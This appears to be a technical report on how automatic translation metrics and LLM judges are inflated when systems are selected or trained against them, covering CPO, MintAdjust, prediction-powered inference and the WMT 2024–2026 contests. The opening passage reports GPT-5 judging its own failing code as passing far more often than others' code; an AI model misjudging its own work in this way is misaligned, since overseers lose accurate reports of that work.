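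Three of the same researchers, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), later studied how language models judge their own output in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used tasks whose answers a program could check, which ruled out differences of taste. In one task, the judge had to predict whether a piece of code would pass a given test. When the code failed, OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own code as for an unrelated model's. GPT-5 was still one of the most accurate judges, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. A likely reason for the bias is that the same misreading of a problem affects both the code a model writes and its verdict on that code.

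Pombal and colleagues also tried a majority vote of five judges from different model families, on a task with simple rules such as "no commas". The vote was at least as accurate as each judge alone and less biased towards its members, but some bias remained. Including accurate judges mattered more than including judges from different families.

### What combining metrics can fix

In the Gemini study's wide mix, each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the system kept the one with the best average rank. In the example about the seller, CometKiwi and COMET22 gave the "stock" translation a low score, so the mix chose a different one. Removing the word-overlap metrics barely raised the human error score, from 1.27 to 1.28. But combining only MetricX and MetricX-QE gave 1.53, no better than greedy output. Adding metrics helped when the new ones came from other families.

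The best-of-100 model gives the same result. If a system selects by the average of *k* metrics, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

Adding metrics shrinks the second term but not the first. The table gives the true gain when the system selects among 100 candidates by the average score.

| Number of metrics | True gain, unrelated errors | True gain, errors correlated at 0.5 |
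|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 2.01 |
| No limit | 2.51 | 2.05 |

However many metrics with errors correlated at 0.5 the developer adds, they can't do better than two metrics whose errors are unrelated.

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes translation models trained by reinforcement learning on a mix of MetricX, chrF, a model that marks errors in the style of MQM, a naturalness judge and a general reward model. MetricX had also picked the best of 128 candidates for the synthetic training data. For the largest model, MetricX's error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09, averaged over 55 language pairs, and COMET22 rose from 83.1 to 84.4. Google took the rise in COMET22 as a sign that the improvement carried over to a metric not used as a reward.

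Human raters mostly agreed, giving the new model lower error scores than the original in seven of ten language pairs. When the target language was German, the two models scored about the same. From English to German, the MetricX score fell from 1.63 to 1.19, while the human score went from 2.2 to 2.3 on a different set of texts. From Japanese to English, the new model was clearly worse, with 13.4 against 11.6. Google traced this to mistranslated names, the same kind of mistake that Amrhein and Sennrich had found COMET penalised too little. The mix of rewards improved translation overall, but the second metric's scores did not show where the new model had failed.

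Metrics from different families sometimes miss the same errors. Liu and colleagues report that the Korean translation MetricX rated highly when the task called for Chinese also scored 97.90 out of 100 on xCOMET. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) found a similar problem in Russian-to-English translation of passages containing internet memes. Three strong learned metrics tended to rank unaided translations among the best and those made with an analysis of the memes among the worst, while the human evaluator ranked them the other way round. Averaging the three metrics would have made a developer more confident in the wrong order.

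### Corrections that use only metrics

MintAdjust, the correction that *Adding Chocolate to Mint* proposes, tries to estimate what the interfering metric would have said without interference. For COMET22 it works in three steps:

1. Score translations that nobody selected with COMET22, using COMET22 and several other metrics.
2. Train a statistical model (a random forest, which averages many small decision trees) to predict COMET22's score from the others.
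3. Score the translations selected with COMET22 using only the other metrics, and use the model's prediction in place of the actual COMET22 score.

MintAdjust needs no human ratings, but the scores it takes from other metrics are inflated too, because those metrics share some of COMET22's errors. The researchers acknowledge this and hope that a large, varied set of metrics will reduce the bias.

If MintAdjust uses a straight line to predict COMET22 scores from only one other metric, the adjusted score is that metric's score on a new scale, so it ranks systems in the same order. With several metrics, MintAdjust is in effect a weighted combination of them, with the weights fitted to COMET22's scores rather than to human ratings.

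Its advantage was tiny on data from the 2024 WMT contest. The researchers compared one system that had used COMET to select its translations against rival systems, and measured agreement with human raters on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Metric | All rivals | Strongest rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET22, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
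| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust beat the uncorrected metric by 0.0001 against all rivals and by 0.0071 against the strongest. Neither MetricX nor xCOMET did better than COMET22, even though COMET22 had shaped the output, so switching to either of them would not have helped.

Some variants of MintAdjust did better. One that used only reference-based metrics as inputs and was trained on translations from all the other systems gave 0.8656. But the researchers found this combination by comparing variants on the same contest data, so its advantage may be smaller on new data. Variants that used only word-overlap metrics gave at most 0.6505.

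Soetedjo and colleagues instead try to reduce the problem within MBR decoding. When they selected translations with COMET, the COMET score rose by 8.0 points, CometKiwi by 4.9 and BLEURT by 3.3, while BLEU fell by 0.5. To reduce the problem, they put the scores of all candidates against all pseudo-references in a table and use singular value decomposition to split it into a few broad patterns and many small irregularities. They keep only the one to three strongest patterns and use the simplified table to choose a translation.

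When BLEURT was the selecting metric and only the strongest pattern was kept, BLEURT's own score fell from 61.1 to 60.1 and BLEU rose from 21.8 to 22.3. The gains were small, there was no benefit when BLEU was the selecting metric, and the study used only other metrics to judge the translations.

This method assumes that a metric's errors are irregular and true quality forms the broad pattern. It may remove the effect of an odd score against one pseudo-reference, but BLEURT's hotel review scored well against nearly any reference. That is itself a broad pattern, so the method would probably keep it.

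### Remedies that add outside information

None of these corrections adds information that the metrics lack. The language and word-matching checks that Liu and colleagues added to their training reward do add some, but each check covers only a failure that somebody has already noticed. The same is true of the filters that ETS added to e-rater.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings of translations that a metric has selected and training a new metric on them. The training data would then include examples of the errors that selection tends to pick out. They warn that this approach would be expensive and that the new metric might work only for the translation system and selecting metric that produced those examples.

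Using human ratings to correct the average score costs less than using them to correct the metric. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to do this. Suppose a developer has two systems' translations of 900 sentences and can afford human ratings for 100, chosen at random. On the other 800, the new system leads by 3.0 points on the metric. On the rated 100, it leads by 2.8 points on the metric but only 0.5 in the human ratings. The metric therefore overstates the lead by 2.3 points, and the corrected estimate is 3.0 − 2.3 = 0.7.

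The method first multiplies the metric's scores by a weight. If the metric predicts human ratings poorly, the weight is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human ratings. The share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's and the raters' score differences on single sentences. A correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the ratings, and 0.7 saves about half.

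Gao and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing samples from contest data with known human ratings. When they used only GEMBA, which prompts a language model to grade translations, the 95 per cent confidence intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference between two systems only about 30 per cent of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95 per cent of the time and were still narrower than those from the human ratings alone. The usual significance test could give too many false positives when very few sentences had been rated, so they also developed a test that randomly reverses the signs of the score differences. This test doesn't rely on a normal approximation, but it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

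The correction should also work for translations selected with the metric if people rate a random sample of the selected translations. The method then estimates any inflation from the rated sentences and subtracts it. But selection tends to weaken the correlation between the metric and human ratings, so the developer would probably need more ratings to get the same precision.

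## Contrastive preference optimisation: metric-chosen translations in place of human references

Reranking and MBR decoding leave a model's weights unchanged. Developers can also train a model on the translations a metric selects instead of on human translations. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) justified this in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* by arguing that the human translations were often worse.

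Xu and colleagues started from ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, and FLORES-200, a collection of sentences that professionals have translated into about 200 languages. They took 2,009 sentences for each direction between English and five other languages: German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Each source sentence had a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. They scored all three with two large reference-free metrics, CometKiwi-XXL and xCOMET-XXL. They labelled the translation with the highest average score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, and discarded the third.

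### The loss

Contrastive preference optimisation, or CPO, adjusts the model to minimise

−log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x)) − log π(y_w | x),

averaged over the training sentences. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the translation *y* of the source *x*, y_w is the preferred translation and y_l is the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much the gap between the two probabilities matters.

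The first term falls as the preferred translation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and the second falls as the preferred translation's own probability rises. If the preferred translation, y_w, were always the human one, minimising the second term alone would be ordinary likelihood training. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate why CPO needs both terms.

| Stage | Log probability, preferred | Log probability, rejected | First term | Second term |
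|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −15 | 0.97 | 20 |
| Both less probable | −30 | −45 | 0.20 | 30 |
| Preferred more probable | −14 | −24 | 0.31 | 14 |

The first term is lowest in the second row, where the model has become less likely to produce the preferred translation, but its probability of producing the rejected one has fallen even more. The second term penalises that outcome.

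The first term is a simplified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO also compares each probability with the one given by a frozen copy of the starting model. CPO leaves out this copy, which halves the memory and computation.

### How often machine output outscored the human version

The table shows the CometKiwi-XXL scores on FLORES-200 and the share of sentences on which each system scored higher than the human version.

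| Translation | Into English | Beat human version | Out of English | Beat human version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human version | 85.31 | – | 87.85 | – |
| ALMA | 88.33 | 73% | 85.62 | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79% | 87.30 | 49% |

On xCOMET-XXL, the shares for translation into English were 60 per cent for ALMA and 54 per cent for GPT-4. Out of English, they were 35 and 38 per cent.

The way FLORES-200 was built probably explains much of the difference between directions. Its sentences come from English websites, and translators translated them into the other languages. For translation into English, the "reference" is therefore the original sentence, and the "source" is a human translation of it. Any mistake by the translator makes the original look like a poor translation.

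This affects Xu and colleagues' example of a flawed reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." CEP is Haiti's provisional electoral council. They fault the sentence for leaving out information and prefer GPT-4's version, in which Martelly has been selected for the council for the fifth time. But Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and the original English almost certainly means that this was the fifth council under him. The Chinese translator seems to have misread it, and GPT-4 translated the misreading faithfully. A metric is right to score GPT-4's version higher as a translation of the Chinese, but the example isn't evidence of careless human translation into English.

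In translation out of English, where the references really are translations, they scored higher on average than both machines on both metrics. Xu and colleagues get more support from the WMT contest texts they used for testing, where GPT-4 scored above the references in both directions (82.60 to 80.10 into English and 83.83 to 83.47 out of English).

### The results

On contest texts, CPO raised scores on both metrics for translation into and out of English. CometKiwi-XXL rose more out of English (by 3.08 points, against 0.93 into English), while xCOMET-XXL rose more into English (by 2.37, against 1.29). The table gives the out-of-English averages over the five languages.

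| System | BLEU | COMET22 | CometKiwi-XXL | xCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | – | – | 83.47 | 92.85 |
| GPT-4 | 33.23 | 87.68 | 83.83 | 93.23 |
| Contest winners | 38.98 | 88.40 | 84.81 | 93.78 |
| ALMA | 31.87 | 87.00 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| ALMA, likelihood training on preferred translations | 30.90 | 87.07 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| ALMA after CPO | 27.03 | 87.74 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

The new model scored higher than GPT-4, the contest winners and the human references on the two metrics used to choose its training targets. The contest winners still scored higher than the new model on COMET22 and BLEU, which compare translations with human references, and the new model's BLEU score was almost five points lower than ALMA's.

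Xu and colleagues give more weight to the reference-free scores because flawed references can distort the reference-based ones. They add that the contest winners may have trained on text very similar to the test material, which would raise their BLEU scores. Both points are reasonable, but the evidence that the references were flawed came mostly from CometKiwi-XXL and xCOMET-XXL, the same metrics used to choose the training targets and measure the headline results.

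### Two readings

On one reading, CPO picks the best of three drafts, as a sensible editor would. The expert markings that Kim and colleagues examined show that human references contain errors, and a developer doesn't have to train on a bad one. The metric also doesn't need to be very accurate for the choice to help. In the best-of-100 model, using an imperfect metric to pick the best of three candidates raises true quality by about 0.60, although the gain measured by the metric is 1.20.

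The other reading is that the metrics give low scores to the way people translate, as Prism-src did to free rewording. If CometKiwi-XXL and xCOMET-XXL do the same, good references will often be used as rejected translations, and the model will learn to avoid writing like them. Its scores will then rise even if readers see no improvement. *M2PO* (2025), which proposes a similar training method, warns that such metrics can favour fluency over faithfulness to the source.

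Xu and colleagues devoted part of the paper to asking whether the translations were "really better or just metric-preferred". The scores in the tables are consistent with either answer.

They first repeated the training with only one metric used to choose the targets. With CometKiwi-XXL alone, the xCOMET-XXL score for translations out of English still rose from 92.76 to 93.97, almost as much as with both metrics. This is weak evidence, since the two metrics come from the same developer and probably share many errors. BLEURT is more independent, and its score rose from 75.02 to 76.04.

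Xu and colleagues' second argument that CPO probably didn't succeed by exploiting the metrics' biases is that likelihood training and DPO, using the same preferred translations, slightly lowered the metric scores for translation out of English. If the biases were easy to exploit, those methods would have exploited them too. But the same reasoning would show that CPO couldn't have improved real quality, because the other two methods apparently didn't do that either. A likelier explanation is that likelihood training and DPO were less effective at raising the score, whether by improving translations or by exploiting biases. When Xu and colleagues added the likelihood term to DPO, its CometKiwi-XXL score rose from 82.07 to 84.74, most of the way to CPO's 85.74.

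Xu and colleagues also had about 2,100 human preferences between Google Translate and GPT-4, for English to German and English to Chinese. Adding these to the training data made almost no difference. They suggest that there were too many ties and that the raters may have been biased, since the raters sometimes chose Google's translation when one of the paper's authors preferred GPT-4's. Raters do make mistakes, but the paper does not report that people checked the metrics' choices in a comparable way.

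### The human evaluation

The best evidence in the paper comes from four bilingual speakers, who graded Chinese-to-English translations of 400 sentences from 0 to 6 without knowing which model had written them. The average grade rose from 4.86 for ALMA to 5.16 after CPO. The new translation was better for 37.5 per cent of sentences, worse for 22.2 per cent and tied for the rest. With about 240 untied sentences, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. BLEU for Chinese-to-English had fallen by more than two points, so the fall did not mean that the translations had become worse.

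The improvement from Chinese to English is therefore real, but we can't assume the same for the other nine directions. The raters may have seen the largest improvement into English, since CometKiwi-XXL rose by 2.76 points for Chinese and by less than 0.8 for each of the other four source languages. xCOMET-XXL, however, rose more for Czech and Icelandic than for Chinese. Nobody rated translations out of English, where BLEU fell most. The raters also compared the new model only with the old one, so their grades don't show whether it translates better than GPT-4, the contest winners or the people who wrote the references.

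### Why word overlap fell

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* to see how CPO affects different families of metrics. They varied the metric they used to choose the preferred translations and the candidates they could choose from. When they used xCOMET, scores on xCOMET, CometKiwi and chrF all rose for translation into English. The results for translation out of English were less consistent.

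| Training | Chosen by | xCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA) | – | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Likelihood training on preferred translations | xCOMET | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO, all three candidates | xCOMET | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO, no human references | xCOMET | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO, ALMA's own translations only | xCOMET | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |
| CPO, all three candidates | chrF | 88.89 | 80.99 | 42.50 |

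With all three candidates, CPO raised the two learned metrics and lowered chrF, as we'd expect from a circular gain. But likelihood training on the same preferred translations raised all three scores, so the translations xCOMET chose can't be the whole cause of the fall in chrF.

In the last row, chrF always chose the human reference, because a reference matches itself perfectly, so CPO trained ALMA to write like it. Yet the output became much less similar to human references, and the learned metrics' scores also fell. CPO thus seems to work badly when the two translations in a pair come from very different writers, even when the human one is the target. The model may then learn to avoid everything typical of the rejected writer, including good wording. *X-ALMA* (2024) calls this "over-rejection" and warns that the large change of style can hide a few real translation errors.

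To avoid such contrasts, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations of each sentence from ALMA and built pairs from them. After they tuned the quality of the pairs, CometKiwi reached 83.47, almost the same as with all three candidates, and chrF fell only to 49.11. The best results came when the preferred translations scored about 5 per cent above ALMA's usual output and the rejected ones about 10 per cent below it.

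A developer can therefore get nearly all the gain in the learned metrics with little loss of overlap. That makes the circular reading less likely but doesn't rule it out, since chrF could stay level while accuracy declined. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used no human raters and list this among the study's limitations.

### Human references against metric-chosen targets

Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, had already trained on metric-chosen translations, for a more practical reason. MBR decoding and reranking are slow, so the researchers ran them once, while preparing the training data, and trained a 375-million-parameter model to produce the chosen translations directly. For each sentence, they drew 256 candidates, chose one either by MBR decoding with BLEURT or by reranking with a reference-free version of MetricX, and did not train on the rest.

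They graded the results mainly with COMET20, an older version of COMET that had not been used to choose any of the targets, though it was trained on the same human ratings as BLEURT. Nine professional translators also marked errors in the output of five systems. These are some of the English-to-German results.

| Training | COMET20 | Human error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.79 | 1.422 |
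| Human references | 60.95 | 1.183 |
| Own translations of the same sentences, chosen by MetricX | 59.63 | not rated |
| Human references, then own translations chosen by MetricX | 61.11 | 1.099 |
| Human references, then PaLM-2's translations chosen by MetricX | 62.35 | 1.085 |
| PaLM-2's translations chosen by MetricX, no references | 62.34 | not rated |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because both models learned from the same 30,426 source sentences. The model trained on human references scored 1.3 points higher. From English to Japanese, with only 1,000 sentences, the model trained on the metric's choices scored slightly higher (51.39 against 50.96).

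Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that targets from PaLM-2, a large Google language model, beat human references. The last row supports this on COMET20, but that comparison changes several things at once. PaLM-2 translated 200,000 sentences instead of about 30,000, it was a much stronger translator than the model being trained, and it had been trained on the human references. Another of their experiments isolates the metric's contribution better. A model trained first on human references and then on PaLM-2's ordinary translations reached 61.61 on COMET20, while one trained instead on PaLM-2 translations chosen by MetricX in the second stage reached 62.35. The metric's choice therefore accounted for about half of the extra gain.

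The human ratings support a narrower conclusion. Training on human references reduced the error score by 17 per cent, and subsequent training on metric-chosen translations reduced it by a further 7 to 8 per cent.

### Languages in which the metric chose nothing

In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) used no human references in this stage of training. Their model translates from English into 30 languages. In each of five rounds, it produced 65 translations for each of 8,000 sentences. The researchers took the translation CometKiwi scored highest as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those that scored clearly lower. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO and started the next round with new translations from the improved model.

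They did this for only five target languages (Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish) but tested all 30. COMET, BLEURT and CometKiwi scores rose for every language, and BLEU scores rose for all but Hindi. Professional translators then marked errors in 100 Japanese and 100 Lithuanian passages, two languages outside the five.

| Language | Error score before | Error score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
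| Japanese | 6.256 | 5.223 | 17% |
| Lithuanian | 6.402 | 5.030 | 21% |

Both reductions were statistically significant. The model can't have learned CometKiwi's quirks in scoring Japanese or Lithuanian, because CometKiwi was never used to choose translations in either language. It could still have learned general habits that CometKiwi overrates, such as smooth wording at the expense of accuracy, but the translators would probably have noticed those.

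The model also improved in ways specific to languages outside the five. Latvian spells foreign names by sound and adds case endings, so Deng Xiaoping becomes "Dena Sjaopina" in one test sentence. The original model often left such names unchanged, but after training it nearly always adapted them. Uhlig and colleagues think the model had learned both ways of writing names from training data of mixed quality, and that rewarding good translation in five languages made the better one more likely in the others.

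This supports their case against treating human training data as the standard. Much of that data comes from automatically matched web pages, and they cite an audit that found mismatched meanings in 15 per cent of pairs in one large collection and 32 per cent in another. When they applied the method to a second model, that model got worse at predicting its own training data while its metric scores rose. This could also mean that the model was drifting towards whatever the metric scores highly, but the human ratings of the first model make it more plausible that moving away from such data was an improvement.

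The original model averaged about one major error per passage, so it had plenty of room to improve. Kovacs and colleagues found much less benefit when a single metric selected from Gemini's translations, which had far fewer errors to begin with.

### Ratings of the targets themselves

Human ratings of a model before and after training can show that it improved, but not that the metric's preferred translations were better than the human references it rejected. A model may improve even if many of its targets are worse than the references they replaced. To check the metric's choices, raters need to compare the preferred and rejected translations without knowing which is which.

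*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) compares a metric's preferences with those of raters on 200 English-to-Spanish training pairs. Raters agreed with the metric on 112 pairs and disagreed on 66, more than a third of the untied pairs, with 22 ties. They gave the metric's preferred translations an average of 74.97 out of 100 and its rejected ones 72.79, a difference of only about two points. Raters also graded the trained model higher than its baseline on 200 test sentences, so training on targets this noisy can still help.

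A similar check on the pairs where Xu and colleagues' metrics rejected the human version would directly test their claim about references. To learn which targets train better models, raters would need to compare two models trained on the same sentences, one with human references and one with the metric's choices. Finkelstein and colleagues trained such a pair, but their translators rated only the model trained on references.

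## The WMT translation contests of 2024 to 2026

In the studies above, researchers chose which metric to optimise and how hard. At WMT, the competing teams choose, and they can guess from earlier years which metrics the organisers will use. The organisers rank the entries with metrics and then with human judges, so the results show how far the two rankings differ when teams are trying to place highly. The top entries by metrics in 2024 and 2025 had both used metrics, one to select its translations and the other as a training reward, and both did less well with the judges.

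### How AutoRank combines metrics

WMT's automatic ranking is called AutoRank. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version, which usually combines five scores. Three come from learned metrics: CometKiwi-XL, which works without a reference translation, and xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24, which use one. The other two come from GEMBA-ESA, a prompt that asks a language model to grade a translation without a reference. The organisers ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A.

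The five scores have different scales, so AutoRank first converts each one:

z = (score − median) / (best score − 25th percentile)

AutoRank computes the median and the percentile over all the systems in that language pair, so a very bad system can't stretch the scale and squeeze the others together. It then averages the five converted scores with equal weight and rescales the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems.

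Thirty-seven systems translated English into Egyptian Arabic. Their scores from GPT-4.1 as the judge had a median of 64.1, a 25th percentile of 56.1 and a maximum of 84.5. Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entry from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 75.0, which converts to (75.0 − 64.1)/(84.5 − 56.1) = 0.38. The table shows all five scores, converted in the same way, for that entry and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Higher is better throughout the table, because WMT reversed the sign of MetricX.

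| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT, converted | Gemini, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.7 | −7.6 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| GEMBA-ESA, Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GEMBA-ESA, GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT had the highest average and got 1. The lowest average was about −1.68, so Gemini's AutoRank is 1 + 36 × (0.62 − 0.32)/(0.62 + 1.68), or about 5.7. (The published figure is 5.6. The difference is rounding.)

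Both language models scored Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the three learned metrics, which make up three-fifths of the average, all scored Shy-hunyuan-MT much higher. If AutoRank had used only the two language models, Shy-hunyuan-MT would have come eighth. Kocmi and colleagues list the strong correlation between learned metrics as one of AutoRank's limitations.

The organizers had included the language models in the score partly to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank their output with a metric. But some entrants had already used GEMBA-ESA as a reward in training, so that part of the score was open to interference too.

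GPT-4.1 and Command A also competed as translators. Neither model clearly favoured its own translations in Egyptian Arabic or Czech, the two language pairs with full published scores that are easiest to compare. For example, Command A ranked its own Arabic translations eighth, while GPT-4.1 ranked them tied for third.

### Which entries the judges saw

The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems the human judges would rate. Thirty-six teams entered in 2025, and the organisers collected translations from many commercial and openly available models as well. They could not afford to have people rate them all, so they chose about 18 systems for each language pair.

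The organisers first selected the eight "constrained" systems with the best AutoRank scores. A constrained system has at most 20 billion parameters, and its developers must release its weights. The organisers then filled the remaining places with the highest-ranked of all the other systems. For English to Egyptian Arabic, this procedure included the 8-billion-parameter version of Cohere's AyaExpanse, which had an AutoRank of 9.7, and excluded the 32-billion-parameter version, which had a better AutoRank of 8.4.

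AutoRank was the official final result for systems that missed the cut. Human evaluation could therefore correct the rank of a bad system that metrics overrated, but not the rank of a good system that metrics underrated enough to exclude. Because the excluded systems have no human ratings, those ratings cannot be used to work out how often good systems were excluded.

Metrics also influenced other parts of the contest. The organisers published a list of recommended training texts, most with CometKiwi22 scores that teams could use to filter them. This is the indirect kind of interference, and CometKiwi22 is closely related to one of AutoRank's five metrics. A learned model also chose the hardest news articles, speeches and social media threads for the test. It used only the source texts, so it could not favour any entry's wording.

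### Tower-v2 and Shy-hunyuan-MT

In 2024, the translation company Unbabel, whose researchers had developed COMET, entered Tower-v2. The system generated several translations and used COMET to choose among them. It came first in every language pair by metrics, but not with the human judges.

The same thing happened in 2025 with Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with only 7 billion parameters. Tencent had trained it by reinforcement learning, using xCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge to compute the reward. AutoRank used xCOMET-XL, a smaller metric from the same family.

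In English-to-Czech translation, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored best on all three learned metrics but came third with both language models. Its lead was especially large on xCOMET-XL, where it scored 0.639 to Gemini's 0.574. It also led on CometKiwi-XL and MetricX-24, which were not part of its reward, so a developer who checked the xCOMET score against either of them would have found nothing wrong.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by AutoRank in every language pair except the one with Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. It came 21st of 35 in Bhojpuri, where AutoRank used only chrF++ because nobody had established whether the other metrics work for that language. The system may have ranked low because it was weak in Bhojpuri, rather than because the learned metrics were missing,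 since it must have come first in Maasai, where AutoRank also used only chrF++.

For most languages, the human judges used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking each error as minor or major and then grading the passage from 0 to 100. These were some of the results for Shy-hunyuan-MT when it translated from English.

| Target language | AutoRank | Result with human judges | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
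| Japanese | 1.0 | Rank 8–12 | – |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | Score 63.2 | Score 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | Score 3.2 | Score 78.5 |

The system has a range of ranks for Japanese because the ratings couldn't reliably separate it from its neighbours. Even at the top of that range, seven systems ranked above it.

Training on metrics need not have caused the Arabic score of 3.2, which looks like the worst failure of the three. The task called for the Egyptian dialect, but systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and books. The score is therefore low mostly because the judges refused to accept the wrong variety. This explanation does not apply to Icelandic or Japanese. The Arabic result does expose a gap in AutoRank, because the GEMBA-ESA prompt named the target language to catch text in the wrong one, yet GPT-4.1 and Command A still gave the system about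 75 out of 100.

### What the metrics got right

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the constrained systems. In ten language pairs, it was in the top group within that category, meaning its ratings were not reliably lower than those of the best system. A team that used AutoRank to choose a small translation model with public weights would have chosen well.

AutoRank erred mainly by placing the model trained with a metric reward above much larger models. Kocmi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs, but AutoRank had ranked Gemini second for Czech and eighth for Egyptian Arabic. This fits the earlier pattern, in which optimising a metric improves the output but raises the score much more than the quality. We can't tell how much of the metric-trained model's quality came from the reward without comparing it with a version trained without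 that reward.

The human translations did not win everywhere either, reaching the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. They were all real translations, unlike some of the FLORES-200 references, because the organisers used only texts originally written in the source language. In most languages the judges preferred at least one machine translation. But in Icelandic the human translation was far ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT, so only new judgments could show whether the human or the machine translation was better in a given language.

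### The 2026 rules

The rules for 2026 removed most of AutoRank's official role. The organisers announced that they would publish no preliminary ranking by metrics and would no longer use metrics to drop weak systems (WMT, 2026). They planned to have people judge every main entry except obviously broken ones. If far too many teams entered, they might also remove the worst of the unconstrained systems.

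They planned two changes to the human evaluation. The first was to make it contrastive, by showing each judge several translations of the same passage together, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. The second was "dynamic sampling", which saves money by collecting more ratings for some systems than for others.

Several of the organisers had worked out a method for this. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, start from the observation that a contest mostly needs to know which systems are best. Exact ratings for the system in 30th place are a waste of money. Their method has four steps:

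1. People rate every system on the same small set of passages.
2. The organisers rank the systems by their average rating so far.
3. They pick one system at random, with a probability proportional to 1/rank, and have people rate it on one more passage.
4. They update the ranking and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the money runs out.

With ten systems, the sum of 1/rank is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93. If the ranking stayed the same throughout, the first system would get about 341 of every 1,000 ratings and the tenth about 34, compared with 100 each under an equal split. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so the first system's average would be about 1.8 times as precise as under an equal split, and the tenth's about 0.6 times as precise.

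Zouhar and colleagues prove that this choice is best under certain assumptions. If the ratings of all systems are equally noisy, the probability of picking a system should be proportional to √ω, where ω is the weight of a ranking mistake involving that system. They set ω to 1/rank², which makes the probability proportional to 1/rank. In practice, some systems' ratings are noisier than others', so they also propose a method that picks the system that would add most to the certainty of the ranking.

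Unequal sampling can be unfair if some passages are harder than others. Suppose system A gets 80 on an easy passage and 60 on a hard one, while system B is rated only on the hard one and gets 65. A's average is 70 and B's is 65, although B did better on the only passage they share. Zouhar and colleagues therefore treat each rating as the sum of the system's quality, the passage's difficulty and random noise. This predicts 85 for B on the easy passage, which raises B's average to 75, above A's 70.

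Like AutoRank, this procedure gives more attention to systems that do well early. But the early evidence comes from people, and a system with an unlucky start still has some chance of being picked at every step, whereas a system that AutoRank excluded could not be picked later. Zouhar and colleagues prove that the ranking approaches the correct one as ratings accumulate, as long as each system's chance of being picked never falls below a fixed level.

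Metrics could still influence the systems themselves under the 2026 rules. WMT recommended that teams build on the previous year's constrained systems and offered a tutorial for adapting "the top constrained system Hunyuan". A team that adapted Hunyuan started from weights already influenced by xCOMET-XXL, even if the team never used a metric itself.

### The WMT26 evaluation

The organisers' own account, listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, is titled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The judges also rated pseudo-references from Kanojia and colleagues as if they were another entry. In the ratings the organisers released, Kanojia and colleagues counted 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems. About a fifth of the translated passages in their analysis had ratings from more than one pass, so most depended on a single judgment.

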